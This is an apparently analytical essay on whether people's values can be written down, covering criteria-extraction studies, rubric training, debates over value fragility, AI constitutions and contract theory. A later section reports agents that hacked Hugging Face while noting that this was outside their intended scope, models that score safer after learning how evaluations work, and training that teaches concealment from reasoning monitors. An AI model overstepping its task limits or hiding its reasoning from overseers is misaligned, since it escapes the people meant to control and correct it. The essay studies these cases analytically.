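When a story was posted, and how early in its thread, predicts its votes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model does from the story's text. Some of what the full model has learned may be clues to timing. But among stories with a similar place in the thread, its lead over the criteria shrinks by only about 30%, so timing does not explain most of the gap.

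### From mathematics to jokes

Spangher and colleagues estimate that the criteria people can name explain 85% or more of judgement overall in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic research. For academic papers, the share is 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Even in mathematics, as much as 26% is unexplained for some tasks, partly because people want more from an answer than correctness. Whether an answer passes an automated correctness check barely predicts whether the person who asked will accept it.

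These figures probably understate what people can put into words. On 13 tasks where the comparison was possible, adding the other methods' criteria and an allowance for undiscovered ones cut the average leftover from 38% to 21%. Correcting for spurious cues makes a bigger difference. The full model still beats the criteria on only 3 of the 13 tasks with that correction: story votes, citations, and whether a federal agency agrees with a public comment. Spangher and colleagues consider the other ten uninformative because the correction also removes real quality. That is a fair reason not to treat those ten as evidence against a gap between the model and the criteria, but they aren't strong evidence for one either.

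The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but the articulated share for votes on a Reddit joke forum is about 85%. In humour generally, though, programs can account for only about 30%. One of the strongest criteria for jokes is "misdirection/reveal", which describes how a lot of jokes work. Another is "virality/shareability", which comes close to asking the language model whether people will like the joke. The result is also less secure outside that forum. For staff picks in a comedy show's hashtag contest, the share is 88% in the main results but only 34% in the comparison with other methods.

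The gap also tends to be larger when more people take part in the decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. The criteria leave the most unexplained in crowd votes and the least in experts' picks. This fits Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one person, but most of the variation between tasks has some other source.

A crowd may also contain several groups whose standards are each easy to state. Spangher and colleagues used the criteria to predict which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit forums. The AUC was 0.606 when the criteria were fitted to all four forums together, and between 0.696 and 0.837 when they were fitted to each forum separately. In eight other tasks, splitting the data by subfield did not help, so disagreement between groups explains only some of the gaps. Still, an overseer who pools judgements from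 many people could mistake their disagreements for a value that nobody can express.

### What the lists leave out

A further experiment with the Reddit stories suggests that words can capture at least some of the leftover judgement. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing how people had voted, and Spangher and colleagues trained a model on the descriptions instead of the stories. With all of the roughly 77,000 stories included, this model reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full texts. The descriptions therefore recovered 77% of the full texts' lead over the criteria. In a smaller test, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference.

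So plain words can convey most of what readers respond to in a particular story. But they still need to be combined with knowledge of which kinds of story readers like, which the model learned from votes. Better ways of combining the 144 criteria didn't help, which suggests that weighting them is not the only problem. An overseer in this position could describe every case accurately and still be unable to write down her standard for judging them.

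Some of the missing qualities are easy to name. Two people read texts that had scored well with the full model but badly on the criteria, and many of the qualities they noticed were familiar ones such as clarity, a twist or novelty. Novelty is easy to list as a criterion, but a judge that reads one text at a time has nothing to compare it with. When the language model was asked which jokes regular readers would find cheap or overused, it picked 99% of them. For citations, Spangher and colleagues gave the second predictor information about how similar papers had fared, which raised its AUC from 0.627 to 0.746 and closed 46% of the gap. The same addition did not improve predictions for jokes. At least for citations, then, much of the remaining gap comes from what the reader has already read, which better-worded criteria would not supply.

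Other researchers start from patterns in the data and try to name them. HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva and colleagues (2025), uses a neural network to break texts down into recurring features, keeps the ones that best separate preferred texts from the rest, and asks a language model to name each feature from examples. It was generally the weakest of the published methods that Spangher and colleagues tried, although it produced fewer criteria than the strongest. Spangher's team used a similar technique on the full model and got names such as "domestic subversion via intimate voice". For 11 of the 12 features they named, when a language model scored stories using the name, the scores were almost unrelated to the feature. The names were plausible but inaccurate, like the shoppers' explanations of their choice of stockings. A better name might have worked, so this does not show that the features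 can't be described.

This study calls a criterion "articulable" if a language model can use it to judge a text. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, so it does not test what a human expert could say. Spangher and colleagues argue only that the other explanations they tested do not account for the gap, and they do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge.

### Choosing between texts

Even a modest gap could matter if developers used the criteria to train a model or select its outputs. Among real stories written for the same prompt, the one the full model ranked highest was popular 73% of the time, compared with 67% for the one the criteria ranked highest and 54% for one chosen at random.

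Spangher and colleagues then mixed human texts with ones written by language models and ranked the mixture with each predictor. On average, the full model's top-ranked text came at the 71st percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked text came at the 69th percentile of the full model's. They take this to suggest that choosing by written criteria loses some unstated preference, whereas the full model's choices still mostly satisfy the criteria. But the difference is tiny, and their main text makes it look larger by giving the second figure as 0.6 rather than 0.69. For answers to mathematics questions, the difference was slightly in the other direction. They also acknowledge that, under a simple statistical model, the two figures would be equal even if the full model captured everything in the criteria and more.

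Nobody asked people which of these favourites they preferred. The criteria's top pick was a human-written story in 74% of the larger set of story pools, compared with 55% for the full model, which counts against the idea that the full model is better at judging stories. Nobody trained a model to raise either score. The claim that training on written criteria erodes unstated preferences is therefore still a prediction, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives a reason to take it seriously.

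### Finding criteria by grading

In all these tests people had made their judgements before anyone looked for criteria, but an overseer writing her own list may change her mind as she goes. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied people who were writing criteria for a language model's outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also had to grade outputs, and explain what was wrong with the bad ones, to work out their criteria. Grading led them to revise their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One participant gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad.

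Criteria drift could mean that people are discovering what they wanted all along, or that the examples are changing what they want. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found drift among both experts and lay users but could not determine which explanation was right. Some themes became less common after participants saw outputs, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. For example, someone grading a batch of accurate but dull letters may add "lively" to her list of criteria and forget to mention accuracy.

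A criterion that comes from one case may also fail on the next. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes instructors checking AI-written feedback on students' programs. They hesitated to apply a criterion widely because they could not tell whether it would hold beyond the case that suggested it. The tool built for them shows where else a criterion applies and lets them refine it with good and bad examples. The finished criterion consists partly of words and partly of cases the instructor has recognised as fitting it or not.

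### Rubrics that grow during training

Developers also use lists of criteria to train models. In rubric-based training, a judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the weighted results combine into a score that the model learns to raise. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with asking which of two responses is better, which gives a single verdict without showing what was right or wrong with either. In a small training run in *Autorubric* (2026), with about seven expert-written criteria per prompt, the average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined as training continued.

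A rubric written in advance covers only what its writers expect, and training changes what the model does. Rezaei and colleagues therefore kept adding criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses (*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, 2025). This raised scores on standard tests by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

Comparing responses can reveal a difference that nobody had thought to mention. *RubricCraft* (2026) counts a rubric as incomplete if responses differ in an important way that no criterion covers, such as one using a formula where another uses a constant. But this works only if the responses differ. If every design for a café has a hard floor, comparing the designs will not reveal that customers dislike the echo.

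Some methods keep only the criteria that reproduce people's choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) turns preferences into written rubrics, checks whether each rubric reproduces the original choice, and refines or discards those that don't. This is a sensible safeguard against invented reasons, but if no rubric can reproduce a choice, the list will leave out whatever lay behind it.

Extra criteria can also do harm. In *C2* (2026), a reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself. The remedy included training with both helpful and misleading generated rubrics. After this training, a small model performed as well as it did with rubrics from a model four times its size.

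A rubric can also change from case to case. For research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that rubrics written for each question predicted people's preferences better than general rubrics people had defined. This suggests that a short general list understates how much of people's judgement can be put into words. *Open Rubric System* (2026) goes further by having a language model list the differences between two answers and derive criteria from them.

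But somebody then has to know which criteria suit which question. In the research-report study, a language model writes the rubrics, and neither prompting it nor training it on example rubrics was enough to capture fine differences in what people preferred. It did much better when training rewarded it for rubrics that agreed with people's choices. The rubric it writes for each question is readable, but it learned to choose the criteria from human judgements, and nobody has written down how it does so.

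### Where the additions stop

When criteria come from a single search method, adding more eventually stops helping, even though new ones keep turning up. In the last round of the search on the BBC's most-read articles, 61% of the proposed criteria were new, but the last two rounds had added almost nothing to the AUC. When Spangher and colleagues added criteria from the other methods, the AUC rose from 0.719 to 0.763. The first search had reached the limit of its method before finding all the useful criteria people could name.

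A flat curve therefore doesn't show that an overseer's list is complete. A better check is to train a model on many of her own verdicts and compare how well the model and the list predict her verdicts on new cases. If the model does better, even after she has ruled out spurious cues, her list is probably missing something, though the comparison won't identify what. If the two do equally well, the list may be good enough for cases like those she has judged. It could still omit something that never varied among those cases, because the model couldn't have learned it either.

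## Do language models already know the values that people cannot state?

An overseer might not have to write a list of criteria or give thousands of verdicts if a model has already learned her values from what other people have written. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball". Most could not state the rule for ordering adjectives, but nearly everything they write follows it, so a language model learns it too. Perhaps models learn tact in the same way.

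Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that nobody could program human values into a machine, because people are unaware of most of the values they rely on and could not put exact weights on the rest. A shopper may care about two dozen things, but she couldn't say whether sustainability matters three times as much to her as safety or only one and a half times. Heylighen thinks language models nonetheless absorb people's implicit values along with their knowledge, because they learn statistical patterns from human writing. In his view, the remaining challenge is to make sure models apply the ethical values they have learned.

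This can work only for values that leave some trace in writing. Good letters of condolence are tactful without mentioning tact, and novels are full of people reacting to cruelty. But the taste of a family soup and the change of sound that warned the operators in Shaw's chemical plant leave hardly any trace. Even where traces are plentiful, training on general text has limits. The language model that applied Spangher and colleagues' criteria to Reddit stories had presumably been trained on a great deal of fiction and many opinions about it, yet its scores predicted readers' votes less well than a model trained on the votes did. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first model had to judge by the criteria it was given.

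### Boredom and noses

People were arguing about whether a machine could acquire human values long before language models worked well. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a mind could have nearly all human values and still create a worthless future because it lacked one of them. His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might value the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it had really done either. Yudkowsky thought that more than one value was essential in this way, though not all of them.

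He also doubted that a machine would come to value novelty by itself. Any intelligent system has a reason to explore while it might still find something better. After that, it can keep repeating the best option it has found. On his account, wanting novelty for its own sake is a product of human evolution, and most other minds would lack it.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that this is an odd meaning of "fragile". Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face with no nose doesn't look like a face, but programs that learn from photographs almost never draw one without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, and Grace thinks someone writing down human values from memory makes a similar mistake by leaving out boredom. A system that learned values from plenty of data would be more likely to get them all slightly wrong.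 People's values already differ slightly from one another's, and nobody considers that a catastrophe.

Faces suit her argument because they were also Polanyi's favourite example of something people know but cannot describe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender supports her distinction too. Leaving out two of the four attributes reduced the total value to people from 20 to about 14.1. If the designers had included all four but given diversity and well-being 80% of their proper weight, the total would have fallen only to about 19.9.

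Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, objected that a program for drawing typical faces is the wrong comparison. A system that pursues an objective looks for whatever scores highest, so the relevant test is whether the image a face detector scores highest looks human. Images made that way have often looked nightmarish. Grace's defenders answered that face generators work well because they don't search for the highest score, and that developers could build AI planners the same way. But a planner that stays close to what is typical may be unable to do anything very new, and some of the best outcomes could be unlike anything in its data.

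A different version of the recommender shows how a small error could become a large one. Suppose the system has 20 units of screen space to divide among the four attributes, and the value people get from each is the square root of its share, so the first few units matter most. Equal shares of 5 give a total value of about 8.9. Suppose also that a model learned what people want from ordinary cases, in which every attribute had between 4 and 6 units. Over that range, a straight line fits the square root to within about half a percent, so the model might easily learn the straight line instead. On a straight line, every extra unit adds the same value, however many the attribute already has. If the model gave one attribute even slightly more weight than the others, a system pursuing the model's version would therefore give that attribute all 20 units, and the total value people actually get would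 fall by half, to about 4.5.

Grace wrote that she did not know how to describe a slight difference in objectives that would be catastrophic. The straight line may be an example, because its error is almost invisible in ordinary cases and grows as the system moves away from them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) that found something similar in real reward models. Optimising harder against a learned score at first improved results by the standard the score was meant to represent, and then made them worse.

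I think Grace is right that a learner is unlikely to omit boredom altogether, which was the mistake Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky's conclusion could still hold if a powerful enough system exploits small errors. How much these errors matter depends on how far the system optimizes, as it did in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

### Asking GPT-4 what is good

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. They had long written that the "value identification problem", giving a machine a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, was hard because human values are complex. In a 2017 talk, Soares illustrated the danger with Mickey Mouse, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally did what people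 meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

Barnett was impressed that GPT-4 would state its judgements about values when asked, and that they were nearly as good as an average person's. A programmer could therefore ask a model of this kind whether an outcome was good and use the answer as the missing function. This depends on the model giving its judgements honestly, since an AI that understands our values is no help in specifying an objective if it lies or stays silent. Barnett did not argue that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he did not think that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

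Barnett separated two ways in which an instruction can fail. The words may not capture what the speaker wants, or the listener may not want to follow the instruction. He thought that MIRI's researchers had expected both problems to be hard for AI, and that the first had turned out to be much easier.

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's essay that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences, and that their complexity makes this harder because there is more to get right. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them if it could be built, but they are no reason to think it can be.

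Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, explained why an AI's understanding might improve while its preferences did not. He argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about other subjects too, and training will correct it. But an AI that cares nothing for human welfare can still be excellent at astrophysics. Another participant objected that developers can penalise bad conduct as easily as bad predictions. For example, they can correct a model that has learned never to lie but has not learned when a lie would be justified. Bensinger replied that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well in training because it expected good behaviour to serve that goal, leaving training nothing to correct.

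Soares thought that Barnett's standard was too low. For him, the difficult part was identifying something that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as far as it can, not knowing that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He doubted that ordinary people could identify such a thing directly either. Barnett asked him to name a moral judgement that people could make but models would not soon be able to. Soares suggested testing whether a model could invent certain AI safety proposals for itself, but admitted that this was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind.

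Another reply was that a model with a better understanding of the world has a clearer concept of kindness, but also of what its trainers will reward. If both become easier to learn as objectives, better understanding does not make training more likely to produce the right one.

### Two problems, two verdicts

Barnett seems right about the first problem. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which he quotes, called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions in a form a machine could read, even for simple tasks. People now do something close enough to this every day in ordinary English. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to be so good with language so early, and that this had changed some of their views.

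The same agenda supports MIRI on the second problem. It proposed that machines should learn values from data, but warned that a system able to work out the intended goal might still not pursue it. The worry that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares raise therefore predates GPT-4. Vojtěch Kovařík, another participant, described the remaining disagreement. He was willing to say that current models care about our preferences, but he worried about whether powerful models would care about them robustly, including in new situations or when optimising much harder.

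Neither side discussed another limitation of Barnett's function, which is that an overseer cannot ask whether an outcome has an attribute she has not put into words. If the owner of the café describes her refit by its colours and the number of seats, a model will probably approve, because nothing in the description suggests an echo. But if the plans mention a "new hard floor", the model might warn her about the noise before any customer notices it, putting the attribute into words as the regular's friend did. Models may therefore reduce the number of unnamed attributes even without sharing the overseer's values, as long as they can predict what tends to bother people.

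### Writing for a reader who has the concepts

AI companies now rely on this kind of understanding when they write objectives. Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles. According to Fortune (2026), one of them told the model to choose the response that is least racist or sexist. In the training method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model uses such a principle to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and developers train a reward model on its choices. Developers don't have to define "racist", because the model's own understanding of the word determines which answers score well.

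Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that a list of principles is no longer enough. The company wants to explain its reasons, because a model that understands them should be better at applying broad principles to situations nobody planned for. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that a model should always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions. If training enforces this rule even when it doesn't help the person, the model may generalise and come to care more about covering itself than about the people it talks to, which is a value the rule's author never wrote down and wouldn't want.

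*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, from the University of Oxford, describes the constitution as mostly broad standards. Lawyers use this term for instructions such as "drive with reasonable care", as opposed to rules such as a speed limit. Anthropic does accept that specific rules have advantages, such as making a model's actions more predictable, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make biological weapons.

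OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", but the Spec is not formal in the way McCarthy and Hayes's logic was. It tells models not to be sycophantic, for instance, and "sycophantic" is a thick word that both describes flattery and condemns it. Microsoft published a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

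The phrase "work around the rules" shows how much such documents leave to the reader. It usually means doing something that the words of a rule allow but that defeats the rule's purpose. No list of forbidden workarounds could be complete, because someone could always find a new one. But a reader who knows what the rule is for can often recognise a workaround immediately. Even if the concept is shapeless, Microsoft does not need to define it in non-evaluative terms for a reader who already has it.

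### Where the text runs out

A reader who has the right concepts may still not know what to do when two of them conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading models more than 300,000 requests they had written to force a choice between two legitimate values, such as social equity and business effectiveness. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

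Different companies want different things from their models, so some of that divergence may be intended. The results for five OpenAI models are more informative because these models were supposed to follow the same specification. Cases in which all five broke it were 5 to 13 times as common where the twelve models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues traced many of the problems to the specification's text. For example, the principle of assuming that the user has good intentions can conflict with a restriction on information that might do harm. Three models that judged whether answers complied with the specification agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

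The researchers chose these requests to be difficult, so the results do not show how often the text fails in ordinary use. They do show that readers who understand English and human concepts well can still interpret the same document differently. Zhang and colleagues also found very different answers that all complied with the specification, because it did not distinguish an acceptable answer from the best one. An unnamed attribute could easily go missing here, since an overseer might prefer one compliant answer to another even though nothing in her document favours it.

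*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (Luxi He and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to interpreting a law. Judges disagree about what statutes mean, but appeals and established principles of interpretation limit how freely they can read them. AI training has no comparable safeguards. The researchers had a panel of language models apply written rules to 5,000 real conversations with chatbots. The panel's judgements became more consistent when the researchers revised rules that the models had read differently, and also when they gave the models principles for interpreting the rules, similar to those courts use.

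Consistency helps anyone who has to predict what a model will do, but people can agree on how to apply a rule that is wrong. Replacing "Be tactful" with "Do not swear" would easily make readers agree, but it would also allow very hurtful letters. Rewriting a rule until nobody disagrees about it may remove whatever its author valued but could not define.

OpenAI expects its Model Spec to be incomplete. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which presents tests of how well models follow the Spec, calls it "a living document" that changes as people send feedback and OpenAI finds new cases to cover. Großmann argues that written principles, like reward models and preference data, only shift the alignment problem to the specification, which may not capture what people want. He is right, but the shift can still be worthwhile because people can read a paragraph, argue about it and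 change it, which is much harder to do with the billions of numbers inside a reward model.

### Another meaning of "thick"

Some researchers think plain text is the wrong form for values. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise both preference rankings and what they call "values-as-text", which includes constitutions and model specs. A ranking can't be used to tell a lasting value from an addiction or a passing fad. It records that someone puts her career before her friends, but not whether she does so out of ambition or under pressure. Text can include her reasons, but it can also include slogans, and the format doesn't distinguish the two. Edelman and colleagues say developers end up patching vague principles each time one fails in a new setting, and give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

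The proposed "thick models of value" would have an explicit structure. Such a model might record what someone values, her reasons, and how the value relates to her other values and to her community's norms. In one example, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant works out that she means vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

Philosophers call some concepts, such as cruel, "thick." Anthropologists call a description thick if it includes the social meaning of what people do. Edelman and colleagues borrow the term from both and apply it to the way a system represents values. The instruction "Be kind" is thin in their sense, even though it contains a thick concept, because it has no structure beyond the words. A detailed record of why someone prefers higher scores, and how those scores fit into her life, could be thick in their sense without using a word like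 "kind."

The proposal could help with some of the failures that Zhang and colleagues found, because a model given the reason for each of two principles can use those reasons when the principles conflict. It is less promising for values that people cannot state, since it requires them to state even more. The jam tasters in Wilson and Schooler's experiment gave reasons readily, and their ratings then moved away from those of the experts. A structured record of such reasons would preserve the mistake. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

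### Recognising good work

If language models had absorbed people's unstated standards, they should be able to recognise good work in fields where experts cannot fully define it. Spangher and colleagues' work on jokes gives some reason to doubt that they can. Their language model predicted that regular readers would find 99% of the jokes too obvious or overused, so its general training had evidently not taught it to tell a stale joke from a fresh one.

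Research probably raises the same difficulty. The instruction "Report the key findings" helps only a reader who can tell which findings are key. In Spangher and colleagues' study, academic research was also one of the fields where written criteria left the most unexplained.

A model that writes poor reports might still judge reports by the right standard, just as many people can recognise a good essay without being able to write one. A better test would be to show it several finished reports and see whether it prefers the ones experts prefer. If it didn't, an overseer who relied on its judgement would choose the worse report, whatever the reason for its preference.

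Barnett's optimism is probably more justified for everyday moral questions than for specialist work. People have written about everyday morality for thousands of years, but much of what makes a research report good at a particular organisation may never have been written down.

### Knowing and then doing something else

A model that can identify what people want may still do something else, and tests may not reveal this. Großmann cites a study by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model can look safer because it has learned about the tests.

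This doesn't show that the models had a hidden aim, because they may have become more cautious about harmful requests in general. But an overseer who saw only the benchmark scores could not tell which explanation was right. The result also fits the reply to Barnett that a model that understands people better also understands its graders better.

Developers can penalise bad conduct, as one participant told Bensinger, but the penalty may not teach the model what they intend. Some developers catch misbehaviour with a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but according to research Großmann cites, training a model against such a monitor can encourage it to conceal what it is doing. Developers would need a grader that rewards what users want, including what the grading instructions leave out.

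A clearer case of a model acting against what it knows comes from outside the laboratory. Großmann describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but took part anyway. One wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but concluded that they should continue because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same.

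This is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's view that language models lack goals of their own and mainly need to apply the values they have absorbed. The agent had understood the limits of its task well enough to state them. Stating the objective more clearly might have made the violation more obvious, but the agent had already noticed it.

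## Does it matter that a condition cannot be described in advance if it is recognised when it occurs?

People who sign contracts also have to set terms for situations they cannot yet describe. A company may order a machine that its supplier has not designed, confident that it can tell a good machine from a useless one on delivery. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, the economist Maskin (2002) calls a contract incomplete if its terms depend less on how things turn out than the parties would like. Economists have often attributed incomplete contracts to the difficulty of describing the future, an explanation that Maskin and others have shown is weaker than it sounds.

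Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare AI objectives with contracts. A complete contingent contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every circumstance, so his interests would always match his employer's. A perfect objective would do the same for an AI. Real contracts and objectives fall short in similar ways. Some are incomplete because the parties plan to renegotiate the contract or the designers plan to revise the objective. Others omit a condition because nobody can describe it to a court or because no known training method can teach it to an AI.

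### Payoffs instead of descriptions

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) proves the irrelevance theorem. Suppose the parties to a contract can assign probabilities to their possible gains and losses, but cannot describe in advance the physical circumstances that would produce them. Under certain conditions, they can still write a contract that leaves them as well off as if they could describe those circumstances. The contract deals only with payoffs, and the parties fill in the physical details once they know them.

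A person can plausibly predict payoffs without predicting the circumstances that produce them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, give the example of choosing a route to work. Roadworks and ambulances could both cause delays, but a driver with a good estimate of how long each route takes can choose well without thinking of either.

In the simplest case, the buyer needs only a right of refusal. The grandchildren who cannot describe their family's soup could promise a cook $50 for a pot they accept and nothing for one they reject. If the right soup is worth a little more than $50 to them and any other soup is worth nothing, they will accept only the right one. Maskin and Tirole mention a contract of this form, which works because the parties know in advance what the right good will be worth. If the value might turn out to be high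 or low, the price may have to depend on it, and then the buyer has a reason to understate the value.

### Catching a buyer who lies

Maskin shows how a contract can prevent this. In his example, a seller pays for research that makes a product more valuable to the buyer, and the buyer pays for a component that makes the product cheaper to produce. By the time they trade, both know the product's value and cost, but a court can verify neither. Under the contract, the buyer therefore reports the value and the seller reports the cost. The price is the sum of the two reports plus a fixed amount, possibly negative, that they agreed at the start.

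Suppose the value is 10, the cost is 4 and the fixed amount is −7. If both tell the truth, the price is 7 and each gains 3 from the trade. The formula also gives them good reasons to invest. If the seller's research adds 1 to the value, the price rises by 1, and if the buyer's component cuts the cost by 1, the price falls by 1.

But the buyer can lower the price to 4 by reporting a value of 7, so the contract lets the seller challenge her report.

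1. The seller challenges the report of 7, and the buyer pays him a fine of 5.
2. He offers her a choice between no product for no money and the product for 8.
3. A buyer who really valued the product at 7 would take nothing, because she would lose 1 by paying 8. A buyer who values it at 10 takes the product, because she gains 2.
4. If she takes the product, she has shown that her report was false, and the sale goes ahead at 8. If she takes nothing, the seller pays a fine of 10 for challenging an honest report.

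A buyer who lies and is challenged loses 3 overall, instead of gaining 3 by telling the truth. The seller profits from challenging a lie but loses 5 by challenging an honest report. So the buyer tells the truth and the seller never needs to challenge her. A matching procedure keeps the seller honest about his cost.

This contract does not describe the product, so the product can have an attribute that the buyer has no words for, as long as that attribute affects what she would pay once the product exists. Maskin designed the contract to show what is possible and does not suggest that companies use such contracts, though he notes that auctions and options often work by similar logic.

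### What the parties have to know

The theorem requires people to foresee their payoffs, and Maskin concedes that this may be too much to expect. Dekel and colleagues explain why the requirement is strange when a contingency is truly unforeseen. Someone who has failed to foresee an event has not thought of it at all, which is different from judging it impossible, so just hearing that it might or might not happen can change her decision. They do not think it reasonable to assume that she correctly anticipates what the event would mean for her, although they doubt that dropping the assumption would lead to interesting results. The theorem is therefore more useful for a buyer who has noticed an attribute but cannot describe it than for one who has never thought of it.

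Both parties must also know the value and the cost when they trade, and the court must be able to check that the seller has delivered what he should.

Describing a condition in advance can also matter when the condition is evidence of something else. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works hard and red if he doesn't. Hard work makes a high-quality widget more likely but does not guarantee one, and nobody cares about the colour for its own sake. If the parties could foresee the colours, they would agree to pay him for blue widgets, and he would face no risk if he worked hard. If they can't, his pay has to depend on quality, so he may lose money through bad luck. No challenge can reveal the colour afterwards, because a red widget is then worth as much to everyone as a blue one of the same quality. Similarly, an overseer might have treated some pattern in a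 system's logs as a sign of cheating if she had known about it in advance.

Maskin and Tirole say that almost all the models economists had used to study incomplete contracts exclude such cases, so the theorem applies to those models.

### Can people stick to the punishments?

The seller's fine of 10 creates another difficulty. It cannot go to the buyer, because a buyer who had lied could then turn down the product and collect 10, instead of gaining 2 by buying it. The money must therefore go to an outsider. But just before the payment, the buyer and seller could agree to cancel the contract and split the 10 equally. A buyer who expected this would still turn down the product, because 5 is more than 2, and the challenge would no longer expose her lie.

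Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had already found that a contract can provide for its own revision only in very limited ways when the parties are free to replace it. Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, considered a large number of possible trades, only one of which will turn out to be efficient. As the number grows, any contract that relies on the parties' reports gradually loses its advantage over what they could achieve without being able to specify the trade in advance. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, answered Maskin and Tirole with a model they thought gave incomplete contracts a rigorous basis.

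Maskin and Tirole argue that rational parties to a contract could stop themselves from renegotiating it. The parties could register the contract publicly and carry it out before an arbitrator. They could also add a clause that lets either party collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second contract. Neither would then want to sign a second contract, because the other would have a reason to report it.

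Maskin adds a way to punish unjustified challenges even if the parties can renegotiate. He replaces the seller's fine with a coin toss that decides whether the seller pays the buyer a large sum, say 1,000, or receives it from her. On average the buyer gains nothing, so she has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. But a seller who dislikes risk will not want to make an unjustified challenge. If a computer tosses the coin as soon as the buyer chooses, the parties have no time to renegotiate afterwards. Maskin argues that large enough stakes also work if they can renegotiate before she chooses.

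Other economists have questioned how Hart, Moore and Segal model renegotiation. In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, Lyon and Rasmusen (2001) argue that Hart and Moore's result depends on letting one party extort money by threatening an action that would hurt both. They argue that without this assumption, a simple option to buy achieves the best outcome, however complex the environment. *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* reaches a similar conclusion by treating renegotiation as bargaining with no fixed end, in which one party sets the terms and the other has a permanent option to trade on those terms.

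So the dispute is mainly about whether people can commit to punishments. In Segal's model, having many possible trades is a problem because the parties cannot rule out renegotiation.

### An event that no finite description predicts

In *Undescribable Contingencies*, Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003) construct an event whose probability and consequences everyone understands, and which a court can verify afterwards, but which no written clause helps to predict. They offer Potter Stewart's remark about pornography as a real example, but it is a poor one, because anyone told that a film contained no sex could have predicted his verdict.

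In one model of contracts, each possible state of the world has infinitely many features, each either present or absent, and a contract can mention only finitely many of them. In one version, the possible states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an event occurs in the odd-numbered ones. Half of the odd-numbered states have the first feature and half lack it, and the same is true of the even-numbered states. Each of these four groups splits in half again on the second feature, and so on without end. Someone who knows the first million features of a state still has only an even chance of guessing whether the event has occurred.

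Suppose one person will receive some money if the event occurs and another will receive it if the event does not. Both dislike risk and would like to insure each other. But a clause that moves money between them when certain features are present will move it the wrong way half the time. This would add to their risk, so they do best with no contract.

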